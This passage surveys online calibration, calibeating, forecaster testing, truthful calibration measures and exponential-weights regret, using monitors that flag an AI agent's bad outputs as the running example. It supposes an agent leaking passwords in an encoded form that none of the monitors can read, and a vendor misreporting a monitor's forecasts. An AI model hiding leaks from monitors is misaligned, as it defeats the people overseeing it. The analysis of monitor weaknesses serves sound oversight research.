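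- An oblivious adversary can force an expected error of order at least $T^{0.54389}$ on every forecaster. The problem is therefore harder than coin flips even if the adversary fixes all the labels in advance.

The upper bound again relied on the minimax theorem and came without a practical algorithm. In July 2026, Zhang gave a randomised forecaster whose expected error is at most of order $\log_2(T)\,T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$ on every sequence, with the same unspecified $\varepsilon$. Its running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log_2 T$, which Zhang counts as efficient because it doesn't grow exponentially. But 10,000 rounds would take more than $10^{15}$ steps, ignoring constant factors.

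Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit exponent below $2/3$ that October. They prove that some randomised forecaster has an expected error of order at most $T^{0.662942288}$ against any adversary, but they don't give an efficient algorithm for it. The improvement is mainly of theoretical interest, since over 10,000 rounds it lowers the bound only from 464 outputs to 449, ignoring constant factors. The best possible exponent is between 0.54389 and 0.662942288.

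### Forecasts that differ by a hair

Calibration is difficult to achieve quickly partly because the usual measure, $\ell_1$ error, can change sharply when the forecasts barely change. Suppose half of 10,000 outputs are bad and every forecast is 50%. The $\ell_1$ error is zero. If each forecast then shifts by a different, minute amount, every output is alone at its forecast value, with a gap of about 0.5 between forecast and outcome, and the error rises to about 5,000. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, use this example to argue for measures that change only slightly when the forecasts do.

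In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) describe a forecaster who gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Taken separately, each forecast is far from the actual frequency of rain. But the forecasts differ by only 0.02 percentage points, which is too little to change anyone's plans, and across all 300 days it rains on 90, or exactly 30%.

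The smooth calibration error pools such forecasts. It is the largest value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)$$

over all functions $f$ that stay between $-1$ and $1$ and never change by more than the forecast does. The weights on 29.99% and 30.01% can therefore differ by at most 0.0002, so errors at the two values largely cancel. A closely related measure, the calibration distance, is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. It never exceeds the $\ell_1$ error, and the smooth error is at most twice the distance.

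Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster can keep the expected calibration distance to order $\sqrt T$ against any adversary, but their method requires solving a game too large to solve in practice. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a short deterministic rule. The paper starts from an imaginary forecaster who may choose between two neighbouring grid points after seeing the label. This forecaster picks a pair where the forecasts at the lower point have not been too high so far and those at the upper point have not been too low. It uses the upper point if the output is bad and the lower one otherwise. Each choice pushes the error at that point back towards zero, so no point's error ever exceeds 1, and the total over the $m+1$ grid points is at most $m+1$.

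A real forecaster has to forecast before seeing the label, so it computes the same pair of points and announces either one, which is at most $1/m$ from the imaginary forecast. Over $T$ rounds, this adds at most $T/m$ to the calibration distance. With $m=\sqrt T$, the total distance is at most $2\sqrt T+1$ on every sequence, or 201 after 10,000 rounds.

Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair can keep the distance to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$ against the coin-flipping adversary, by shifting its forecasts slightly away from 50% to offset earlier errors. This adversary therefore doesn't prove that $\sqrt T$ is the best possible rate here. The best lower bound Qiao and Zheng could prove was $T^{1/3}$, with an adversary who flips coins until the error is large and then repeats one label.

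*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) closed the gap. Its adversary replaces the fair coin with one whose bias depends on the running error. If there have been more bad outputs than forecast, the next output becomes more likely to be bad, and the forecaster can reduce the running error only by forecasting above this raised probability. If there have been fewer, the next output becomes less likely to be bad, and the forecaster has to forecast below the reduced probability. These corrections make its forecasts too extreme, which a smooth test detects. If the forecaster doesn't correct the running error, the error tends to grow until it reaches $\sqrt T/3$, and the adversary then repeats one label to keep it there.

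Ji and Gu prove that for every number of rounds $T$ and every forecasting strategy, including randomised ones, there is a fixed sequence of labels on which the expected smooth calibration error is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$. The adversary who chooses the labels may know the strategy but not its random draws. Ji and Gu report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed part of the proof ideas under their guidance and that they verified the details themselves.

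The upper and lower bounds now have the same exponent, but their constants differ widely. After 10,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees a smooth error of at least 5.8 outputs and a calibration distance of at least 2.9, while the best explicit method guarantees a distance of at most 201.

### Calibration within groups

Calibrated forecasts can still be wrong for every kind of output. Suppose the agent writes 9,000 outputs in English, of which 90 are bad, and 1,000 in other languages, of which 110 are bad. A constant forecast of 2% is perfectly calibrated overall, but it implies 180 bad outputs in English, which is 90 too many, and 20 in the other languages, which is 90 too few.

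Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many possibly overlapping groups, such as those defined by language, task or type of user. A group's error is the $\ell_1$ error counting only that group's outputs, and the multicalibration error is the largest group error.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) shows that multicalibration can be strictly harder than ordinary calibration. Known methods achieve a rate of $T^{2/3}$ for a family of groups, up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of groups and rounds. The paper proves that no method can beat $T^{2/3}$ in general, even with only three groups that don't overlap, whereas Dagan and colleagues had already gone below $T^{2/3}$ for ordinary calibration.

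The three groups depend on how each forecast compares with the output's true probability of being bad, which the forecaster in the proof learns before forecasting. One group contains the rounds where the forecast is well above this probability, another those where it is well below, and the third those where it is about right. Pooling different risks under one forecast, the strategy that beats honest rounding, builds up errors in the first two groups. If the forecaster forecasts honestly instead, the full error due to chance builds up in the third.

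Groups such as language or task depend only on the output. For a fixed number of them, the paper finds no such separation, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration method for every combination of groups. This preserves the exponent, but ten yes-or-no groups have 1,024 combinations, or about ten outputs per combination in the running example. If the number of groups can grow with the number of rounds, about as fast as $(\log T)^3$, the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound applies again, up to logarithmic factors.

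A monitor might also distinguish several kinds of bad output, such as rude, false or leaked text. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) notes that worst-case rates worsen as the number of possible outcomes grows.

### Rare bad outputs

For 10,000 rounds, and again without constants, the rates give these errors:

| Guarantee | Exponent | Outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
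| $\ell_1$ upper bound of 1998; general multicalibration | 2/3 | 464 | 0.046 |
| $\ell_1$ lower bound | 0.544 | 150 | 0.015 |
| Smooth calibration, upper and lower bound | 0.5 | 100 | 0.010 |

The running example has 200 bad outputs, and the 1998 rate allows an error more than twice that large. Even a method that reached the $\ell_1$ lower bound could be off by three quarters of the 2% base rate.

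This guarantee is so weak that a useless monitor can meet it. A monitor that forecasts 0% for every output has an $\ell_1$ error of 200, well below 464. Its calibration distance is also exactly 200, within the bound of 201 that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove with all constants included. The grid with 4.6% spacing has the same problem, since it rounds a correct forecast of 2% down to zero.

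Reducing the average error to 0.002, a tenth of the base rate, takes about 125 million rounds if the exponent is 2/3 and 250,000 if it is 0.5. At 10 dollars per audit, labeling every round would cost 1.25 billion dollars in the first case and 2.5 million in the second.

These figures describe the worst case, and a stream with few bad outputs may be much easier. Ji and Gu's adversary makes each output bad with a probability between one quarter and three quarters until it starts to repeat one label. The sequences used to prove the multicalibration bounds have the same range. If the agent's outputs were independent draws with a 2% chance of being bad, a constant forecast of 2% would typically miss the number of bad outputs in 10,000 by around 14, or 0.0014 per output.

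The owner can't know in advance that the data will be so well behaved. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who divides time into periods, each twice as long as the last, and throughout each period predicts the average from past periods. This does very well on independent draws from one distribution but fails completely on arbitrary labels. Several methods from 2026 aim to do well in both cases. The method in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) starts with a coarse grid and splits an interval only after using it many times. It keeps the $T^{2/3}$ rate in the worst case and, without groups, reaches about $\sqrt{JT}$ when the probability of a bad output changes at most $J-1$ times. One update to the agent makes $J=2$, which gives a bound of 141 outputs before constants and logarithmic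 factors. That is still 70% of the number of bad outputs, so an owner would learn more by computing the actual calibration error once the labels arrive.

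## Does good calibration show that a forecaster knows anything?

A monitor that assigns every output a 2% chance of being bad is perfectly calibrated in the running example, because 200 of the 10,000 outputs are bad. But it can't help anyone decide which outputs to block, because it gives them all the same probability. A low calibration error therefore doesn't prove that a monitor can distinguish bad outputs from acceptable ones.

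### Calibration and sharpness

Sharpness is how far the forecasts move away from the average rate, towards 0 or 1. It isn't enough by itself either, since a monitor that says 0% or 100% at random is very sharp and useless. Forecasts are informative if outputs with different forecasts also turn out bad at different rates. The Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, covers both calibration and this power to discriminate. With $n_p$ and $f_p$ again standing for the number of outputs with forecast $p$ and the fraction of them that were bad, it splits exactly into two parts:

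$$\frac1T\sum_{t}(p_t-y_t)^2=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_p n_p\,(f_p-p)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_p n_p\,f_p(1-f_p)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The refinement part is the average variance of the labels within each group of outputs that share a forecast. It is low if nearly all the outputs in each group have the same label. It depends only on how the monitor groups the outputs, not on the probabilities it assigns to the groups.

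The next table compares three monitors. One gives every output a 2% probability of being bad. The other two flag the same 500 outputs, of which 150 are bad, and give the remaining 9,500 a probability of 1%. One of these two gives the flagged outputs a probability of 30%, and the other gives them 90%. The scores are rounded sums over all 10,000 outputs. Divided by 10,000, the constant monitor's Brier score is 0.0196 per output.

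| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 0 | 196 | 196 |
| 30% or 1% | 0.2 | 155 | 155 |
| 90% or 1% | 180 | 155 | 335 |

Ranking the monitors by calibration alone puts the useless one first. Ranking them by Brier score puts the 30% monitor first and the overconfident one last, even though those two sort the outputs equally well. Foster and Hart (*Calibeating*, 2023) conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, and that expertise shows up in the refinement part of the score.

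### Removing the calibration error

The overconfident monitor is easy to repair in hindsight, by replacing 90% with 30%. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can do almost as well without hindsight. Whenever the monitor says 90%, the procedure looks up how often outputs with that forecast have been bad so far and announces that frequency instead. They call the result "calibeating", because the new forecasts beat the old Brier score by the old calibration error, apart from a small remainder. If the monitor uses $k$ different forecast values, then on every sequence

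$$\text{new Brier score}\;\le\;\text{old refinement}+k\,\frac{\ln T+1}{T}$$

The remainder arises because the procedure has to use a group's average so far instead of its final average. This adds at most $1/i$ to the summed squared error for the $i$-th output in the group, so $n$ outputs add at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, which is at most $\ln n+1$.

With two forecast values and 10,000 rounds, the remainder is at most about 20. The repaired monitor's summed Brier score is therefore at most 175, whatever the order of the outputs, which is better than the constant monitor's 196. But if the monitor uses 100 different percentages, the bound on the remainder rises to about 1,020, and the guarantee is worthless at this base rate. The groups don't need probabilities attached to them, so an owner could divide the cheap monitor's scores into a few bands and apply the procedure to those. The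 procedure needs a label in every round, and it can't improve how the monitor sorts outputs into groups.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, prove that calibeating is as hard as keeping regret low with a separate learner for each forecast value. For the Brier score, the logarithmic remainder is the best possible, and competing with $N$ monitors at once adds only a term of order $\log N$. The simple procedure's own forecasts may still be miscalibrated. For yes-or-no labels, the paper gives a method that keeps the logarithmic remainder and limits the summed calibration part of its own Brier score to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

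These results depend partly on the choice of score. A scoring rule is proper if the true probability is always an optimal forecast, and the Brier score is one such rule. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an example in which one forecaster calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different proper rule, even though both are perfectly calibrated. But the simple averaging procedure calibeats under every proper rule that doesn't change too steeply with the forecast.

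### Passing a test without knowledge

A tester can't use a pass mark on the Brier score to keep out forecasters who know nothing while also passing every forecaster who knows the true process, whatever that process is. If the labels are fair coin flips, the best forecast is 50% every time, which has a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so the pass mark can't be stricter than 0.25. But anyone can score 0.25 on any sequence by always saying 50%.

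Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that every test with a finite number of rounds has this weakness. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) states the result for a test that receives step-by-step forecasts and the labels and returns "pass" or "fail". Suppose that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the process. Then for any $\delta>0$, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can randomise and pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on every sequence. For example, if the test fails a true expert at most 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing can keep the chance of failing to at most 5.1%.

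The proof uses the minimax theorem in the same way as Vovk and Shafer's randomised game. The forecaster now picks a theory $\nu$ (a complete set of probabilities for the future), and Nature picks the process $\mu$. If Nature moved first, the forecaster could announce $\mu$ and would pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Moving first himself costs him at most an arbitrarily small $\delta$, provided that he may pick his theory at random from some distribution $\zeta$:

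$$\sup_{\zeta}\,\inf_{\mu}\,\Pr(\text{pass})\;=\;\inf_{\mu}\,\sup_{\nu}\,\Pr(\text{pass})\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon$$

The guarantee also covers any process that produces one particular sequence with certainty, so it holds for each sequence separately. In 2008, Eran Shmaya used a theorem about infinite games to extend the result to tests that may require an infinite record.

The argument assumes that the tester knows nothing about how the labels arise, so she must be ready to pass an expert on any process. She also sees only the forecasts actually made, not those the forecaster would have made if the labels had been different. The forecaster is assumed to know the test in advance.

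The theorem proves that a strategy exists but doesn't show how to find it. For some tests, though, the strategy is simple. In *Calibration and Approachability*, Pomatto considers a test that a forecaster passes if he gave the observed labels a higher probability than a fixed benchmark forecaster did. An uninformed forecaster can pick one of the $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ labels at random and use the benchmark's probabilities conditional on that sequence not occurring. This makes every other sequence slightly more probable, so he fails only if the excluded sequence occurs. With 20 labels, the chance of that is less than one in a million.

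Requiring a clear margin over the benchmark would stop this trick. If the benchmark is right, nobody has more than a 1 in 20 chance of assigning the labels 20 times the probability that the benchmark assigns them, by the same bound as for Skeptic's capital. But the test would then also fail the true expert, because he agrees with the benchmark. A monitor's owner may accept this, since a monitor that can't beat "always 2%" is useless even if its forecasts are correct.

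Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that the theorem is good news for a forecaster who only wants calibrated forecasts, because he can produce them whatever happens. But a tester who wants to find out whether the forecaster knows anything learns little from a passed calibration test, because an uninformed but strategic forecaster would almost certainly have passed too.

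### Tests that an impostor can fail

Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the theorem by requiring the forecaster to hand over his entire theory beforehand, with a probability for every possible history, instead of only the forecasts he actually makes. In a simple version of such a test, presented by Pomatto, the tester calculates how many acceptable outputs in a row would bring the theory's probability of "this run, and then a bad output at some point" below 5%. She rejects the theory if the sequence opens with a run of that length and a bad output follows. For the theory that each output independently has a 2% chance of being bad, the run is 149 outputs long. A true theory fails with a probability below 5%. But if a forecaster picks his theory at random, by whatever method, there is a run longer than the test requires for nearly all the theories he might pick. If the sequence opens with that run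 and a bad output follows, the tester will very probably reject his theory.

This test can't be manipulated, but it is weak. If the first output is bad, the test accepts every theory except those that had practically ruled out bad outputs. Olszewski and Sandroni's full test uses many reference sequences instead of one, so an impostor fails on a set of sequences that is large in a topological sense but can still be very improbable. They note that for any finite list of processes, an impostor can arrange to pass with high probability under all of them. After finitely many rounds, the test can reject a theory but can't confirm it. In the running example, the theory also has to cover $2^{10{,}000}$ possible label sequences, although an owner who has the monitor's code could at least try it on some histories that didn't occur.

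Assumptions about the process can also help. If the labels are independent draws with one fixed probability, the tester can ask for that probability in advance and compare it with the long-run frequency. But the always-2% monitor passes this test, because the test checks only whether the forecaster knows the base rate. Exchangeable processes are a wider class, in which the labels behave like tosses of a coin whose unknown bias was drawn from some distribution. Sandroni and Shmaya show that a non-manipulable test exists for this class only if the record is infinite. An infinite record reveals the bias exactly, and the forecasts reveal the distribution the forecaster had in mind. This approach therefore needs an assumption that AI outputs probably violate and more data than anyone can collect.

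Comparing forecasters with each other is more practical. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Among the 500 outputs where one monitor forecasts 30% and the constant monitor forecasts 2%, 30% are bad, so the constant monitor fails. However, two monitors with ten forecast values each would have 100 combinations to check. Two equally uninformed monitors might also both pass.

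Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test compares the probabilities that two forecasters assigned to the observed labels. In the running example, the 30% monitor assigned those labels more than $10^{150}$ times the probability that the constant monitor did. If one forecaster knows the true process, the test never picks the wrong one, but it must sometimes be inconclusive, and in general it needs an infinite record. They also report Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result that if a related test fails to identify the informed forecaster, the two forecasters' forecasts must have been close. None of these comparisons can show that the better monitor is good enough.

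*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) replaces the test with a contract and defines expertise as the ability to gather information. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs. If the payment is 45, the penalty is 100 and there are two outcomes that seem equally likely, someone who can only guess loses 5 on average. An expert who can spend 5 on a study that cuts the chance of a penalty from 50% to 37.5% gains 2.5 on average, so he accepts. A charlatan who is confident in his guess will also accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans under all possible beliefs.

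### Measures that reward misreporting

A forecaster who does know something may have reasons to hide it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who wants to influence a decision and has to pass a calibration test. Truthful forecasts pass, but other forecasts may also pass and serve the expert's interests better. For example, a vendor who wants the agent to run without interruptions could change the 30% monitor so that it always forecasts 2%, which would slightly improve its calibration.

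A forecaster may improve its calibration score by misreporting. A measure is truthful if announcing the true probabilities minimises the expected error. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found that the calibration measures they examined were far from truthful. In their example, a certain 0 and a certain 1 follow each coin flip. Truthful forecasts typically have an $\ell_1$ error of about 23 after 10,000 rounds. The forecaster can bring this down to zero by hiding chance errors as in the previous section, this time saying 50% for whichever certain label is the opposite of the latest flip. The Brier score worsens, doubling from 0.083 to 0.167, but Haghtalab and colleagues don't count it as a calibration measure because it stays well above zero even for true probabilities.

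Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, propose a remedy for the batch setting, where the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any label and the labels are independent draws, each with its own probability. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB, splits the forecasts at a random threshold $q$ between 0 and 1, squares the total error on each side, and averages over $q$:

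$$\text{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,p_t<q}(p_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,p_t\ge q}(p_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

It is truthful because the variances of independent labels add up. If $p^*_t$ is the true probability in round $t$, chance contributes $\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_t p^*_t(1-p^*_t)$ to the expected value, however the forecasts divide the outputs between the two bins. Pooling outputs can't reduce this part, so the forecasts change the expected value only through real miscalibration. With the $\ell_1$ error, pooling does reduce the part due to chance, as it did for the forecaster who announced the overall average against Qiao and Valiant's adversary.

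ATB still measures only calibration. In expectation, it gives all calibrated forecasters the same lowest score, whether or not they can tell outputs apart. On the running example's labels, ATB is 0 for the constant monitor, 0.00002 for the 30% monitor and 0.00095 for the overconfident one.

The batch setting fits an owner who runs a monitor over a fixed file of outputs and reveals the labels afterwards. In live monitoring, labels arrive between forecasts. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can then be exactly truthful if it reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. A forecaster gains most from the offsetting trick when $n$ fair coin flips all come up 0 and $n$ certain 1s follow, at least under a measure that ignores the order of the rounds. Such histories are very rare, so the expected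 gain from misreporting can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct a nearly truthful measure by subtracting an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. Under this measure, the ratio of the truthful forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of rounds grows.

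## How can a decision rule match the best fixed rule in hindsight?

An owner who has to block outputs needs good decisions more than good forecasts. Suppose the owner has ten candidate monitors and doesn't know which will work best on the agent's next 10,000 outputs. Learning theorists call this problem prediction with expert advice. An "expert" is any rule that gives a decision on each output, so the ten could be different models or different thresholds on one suspicion score. For every sequence of outputs, the exponential weights method keeps its total loss close to that of the best of the ten. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls this "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning".

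### Exponential weights

The method gives each monitor a weight, initially 1, and repeats three steps:

1. It draws one monitor at random, with probability proportional to the weights, and follows that monitor's decision.
2. The label arrives and reveals the loss $\ell_{t,i}$ of every monitor $i$, including those that the method didn't follow.
3. It multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}$, so monitors that made a mistake lose influence.

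The step size $\eta$ determines how much influence rules lose when they make errors. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) traces the algorithm to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1989, and to Vovk and to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues in the 1990s. The algorithm needs a label in every round, so an owner who audits only some outputs has to estimate the missing losses.

Suppose the ten monitors block outputs with a suspicion score of at least 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Every mistake adds 1 to the loss, and $\eta$ is 0.043, so a mistake reduces a monitor's weight by about 4%. The first three outputs are:

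- an acceptable one with a score of 0.35, on which the thresholds up to 0.3 raise a false alarm
- a bad one with a score of 0.75, which the thresholds from 0.8 upwards miss
- an acceptable one with a score of 0.55, on which the thresholds up to 0.5 raise a false alarm.

The probability of drawing each monitor changes as follows:

| Thresholds | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
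|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% | 9.70% | 9.83% | 9.62% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 10% | 10.13% | 10.26% | 10.04% |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 10% | 10.13% | 10.26% | 10.48% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10% | 10.13% | 9.83% | 10.04% |

The weights change little at first, but the effect compounds. A monitor that makes 100 more mistakes than another ends up with about 1/73 of the other's weight.

As with sharp calibration, the method has to use randomness. Otherwise, an adversary could make every decision wrong, causing 10,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, while the better of "always allow" and "always block" would make at most 5,000. With random draws, the guarantee covers the expected loss and holds against an adaptive adversary that can't see the current draw. The actual number of mistakes in those rounds typically differs from the expected number by 50 or fewer.

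### The proof

The proof follows the total weight of all the monitors, $W_t$, which starts at $N$. Let $q_{t,i}$ be the probability of drawing monitor $i$ in round $t$, and let $\bar\ell_t=\sum_i q_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}$ be the method's expected loss in that round. If all losses are between 0 and 1, then

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i q_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}\;\le\;e^{-\eta\,\bar\ell_t+\eta^2/8}$$

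The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average of an exponential. The total weight therefore shrinks whenever the method's expected loss is large. But it can't fall below the weight of the best monitor, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that monitor's total loss is $L^*$. Multiplying the ratios over all $T$ rounds gives

$$e^{-\eta L^*}\;\le\;W_{T+1}\;\le\;N\,e^{-\eta\sum_t\bar\ell_t+\eta^2T/8}$$

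and taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\sum_t\bar\ell_t-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because the method is slow to abandon bad monitors. A large $\eta$ makes the second term large, because the method overreacts to single mistakes. The two terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives the standard bound:

$$R_T\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

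*Exponential Weights on the Hypercube in Polynomial Time* (2018) uses the same argument but replaces Hoeffding's lemma with a simpler inequality, which gives a larger constant.

### The size of the bound

With 10 monitors and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 107 mistakes, or 0.011 per round. A thousand monitors would raise the bound only to 186, because it depends on the logarithm of $N$. An owner who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can shrink the step size over time. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) then gives a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ that holds for every $T$ at once. In the example with 10 monitors, this bound is 152.

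No method could do much better in the worst case. If the labels and all ten monitors' decisions were independent coin flips, any method would make 5,000 mistakes on average. The luckiest of the ten monitors would average about 77 fewer, so no method can guarantee an average regret below about 77.

When bad outputs are rare, 107 extra mistakes is still a lot. In the running example, a monitor that allows everything makes only 200 mistakes. If the best of the ten rules makes 150, the method could make as many as 257 under the bound, which is more than the monitor that allows everything.

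An owner who expects few mistakes can get a better bound by choosing a larger step size. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* notes that the proof can use a sharper inequality when no loss is negative, which replaces $\eta T/8$ by at most $\eta/2$ times the method's own total loss. With $\eta=0.175$, which suits a best monitor that makes about 150 mistakes, the regret is at most 29. If the best monitor instead makes 400 mistakes, the same step size still gives a bound of only 53.

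### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Counting every mistake as 1 is a poor choice for a monitor. The method that blocked 500 outputs, 150 of them bad, makes 400 mistakes, while "always allow" makes 200, so exponential weights would give more weight to "always allow". The owner has to set the losses to reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Suppose again that a missed bad output has a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1. We can divide all losses by 20 to bring them back between 0 and 1, then multiply the resulting regret by 20. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates a theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi for losses between 0 and $L$. The second term becomes $\eta TL^2/8$, and the best step size gives a regret of at most $L\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, which is 2,146 in this example. If the best of the ten rules is the threshold with a loss of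 1,100, the method could lose up to 3,246, not far below the 4,000 from always allowing.

This bound allows for a loss of 20 in every round, but only a bad output can cause one. Hoeffding's lemma applies to each round separately and uses only the range of losses in that round, so $TL^2$ can be replaced by the sum of the squared ranges. With 200 bad outputs, that sum is $200\times400+9{,}800=89{,}800$ instead of 4 million. If the owner knows roughly how many outputs are bad, they can set $\eta$ accordingly, and the bound falls to 322. The total loss is then at most 1,422.

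### What the benchmark hides

Low regret is of little use if all the candidates are bad. Suppose the agent leaks passwords in an encoded form that none of the ten monitors can read, and 120 of the 200 bad outputs are leaks of this kind. Every monitor misses all 120, so a method that follows the monitors can have zero regret and still miss at least 60% of the bad outputs.

Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2011) make this objection in general terms in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*. They argue that without assumptions about the sequence, the benchmark itself may do badly, and the regret bound may then be meaningless. Perdomo and Recht agree that nobody can guarantee in advance that the benchmark fits the data.

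The philosopher Gerhard Schurz nevertheless uses such guarantees to justify induction. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes his argument as requiring a method that learns from the errors of the available methods and whose regret per round approaches zero in the long run. The argument justifies relying on such a method as the best option available, but it doesn't show that the method will succeed.

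An owner can improve the benchmark by adding candidates. If one monitor catches only leaked passwords and another only rude replies, the best single monitor misses a whole category, but the rule "block if either one flags the output" covers both. Ten monitors can form 1,023 such rules, one for each non-empty group of monitors. Adding them all to the benchmark raises the bound for losses between 0 and 1 from 107 to 186. None of the monitors reacts to the encoded leaks, so every one of these rules would still let them through.

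The best monitor may change when developers update the agent, and a fixed benchmark does not account for this. Matching a benchmark that switches between monitors requires a modified method. Regret is also calculated on the outputs that occurred, although an attacker might have written different prompts if another monitor had been running.

### Combining forecasts

The regret against the best monitor is much lower if the monitors output probabilities and the loss is the squared error. The method can then output a weighted average of the forecasts instead of following one monitor at random. *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (2026) proves that the regret with $N$ monitors is at most $2\ln N$, however many rounds there are. With ten monitors, the method's summed Brier score is at most 4.6 higher than the best monitor's.

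The proof is the same except for one step. Because squared error is curved, the average of the forecasts has a lower loss than the expected loss of picking one of them at random. This difference cancels the term $\eta^2/8$ that Hoeffding's lemma adds in each round, if $\eta$ is at most one half.

Perdomo and Recht reduce the bound to $\tfrac12\ln N$, or 1.15 for ten monitors, with a defensive forecast. They use the same kind of weights but choose the forecast at which the total weight would change equally whichever label came next. If the monitor that forecasts 30% or 1% is among the ten, the combined forecasts' Brier scores sum to at most about 156, compared with 155 for that monitor alone and 196 for always forecasting 2%.

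### Swap regret

A monitor can turn a forecast into a decision by comparing expected losses. Suppose the loss is 20 for allowing a bad output and 1 for blocking a good one. If an output has probability $p$ of being bad, the expected loss is $20p$ for allowing it and $1-p$ for blocking it, so blocking is better when $p$ exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. Whether an owner can rely on this rule depends on whether the forecasts are calibrated.

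Swap regret measures how much the method would have gained by consistently replacing each of its decisions with another one. With $\sigma$ for the rule that makes the replacements, it is

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell(a_t,y_t)-\ell(\sigma(a_t),y_t)\bigr]$$

Swap regret is a stricter standard than regret against the best constant action, because the replacement can be different for each decision. It also applies to forecasts, with each forecast treated as a decision. With the Brier score as the loss, the overconfident monitor has a regret of 139 against the best constant forecast. Its swap regret is 180, because the replacement rule can replace the 90% forecasts with 30% and also correct the 1% forecasts. This swap regret is the calibration part of the monitor's Brier score.

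Calibration leads to low swap regret because it makes the expected losses that the owner minimises match the actual average losses. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a fraction $p$ of the outputs that received forecast $p$ are bad, so each possible decision's average loss on these outputs equals its expected loss computed from $p$. The owner has already picked the decision that minimises this loss, so no other decision would have done better on these outputs. The same holds for every other forecast value.

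If the fraction of bad outputs is $f_p$ instead of $p$, the calculated difference between allowing and blocking is off by $21\,\lvert f_p-p\rvert$ per output. The swap regret summed over all groups is therefore at most 21 times the $\ell_1$ calibration error. In *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, Derr and Williamson (2024) recover Kleinberg and colleagues' general version of this bound, which has a factor of 4 for proper losses between $-1$ and 1.

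The bound can be far higher than the actual swap regret, because a calibration error adds swap regret only if the forecast and the actual rate of bad outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The earlier forecasts of 1%, 5% and 40% had an $\ell_1$ error of 50 outputs, which allows a swap regret of 1,050, but their actual swap regret is zero. The 5% group contained 7.5% bad outputs, but both numbers are above the 4.8% threshold, so blocking was still right.

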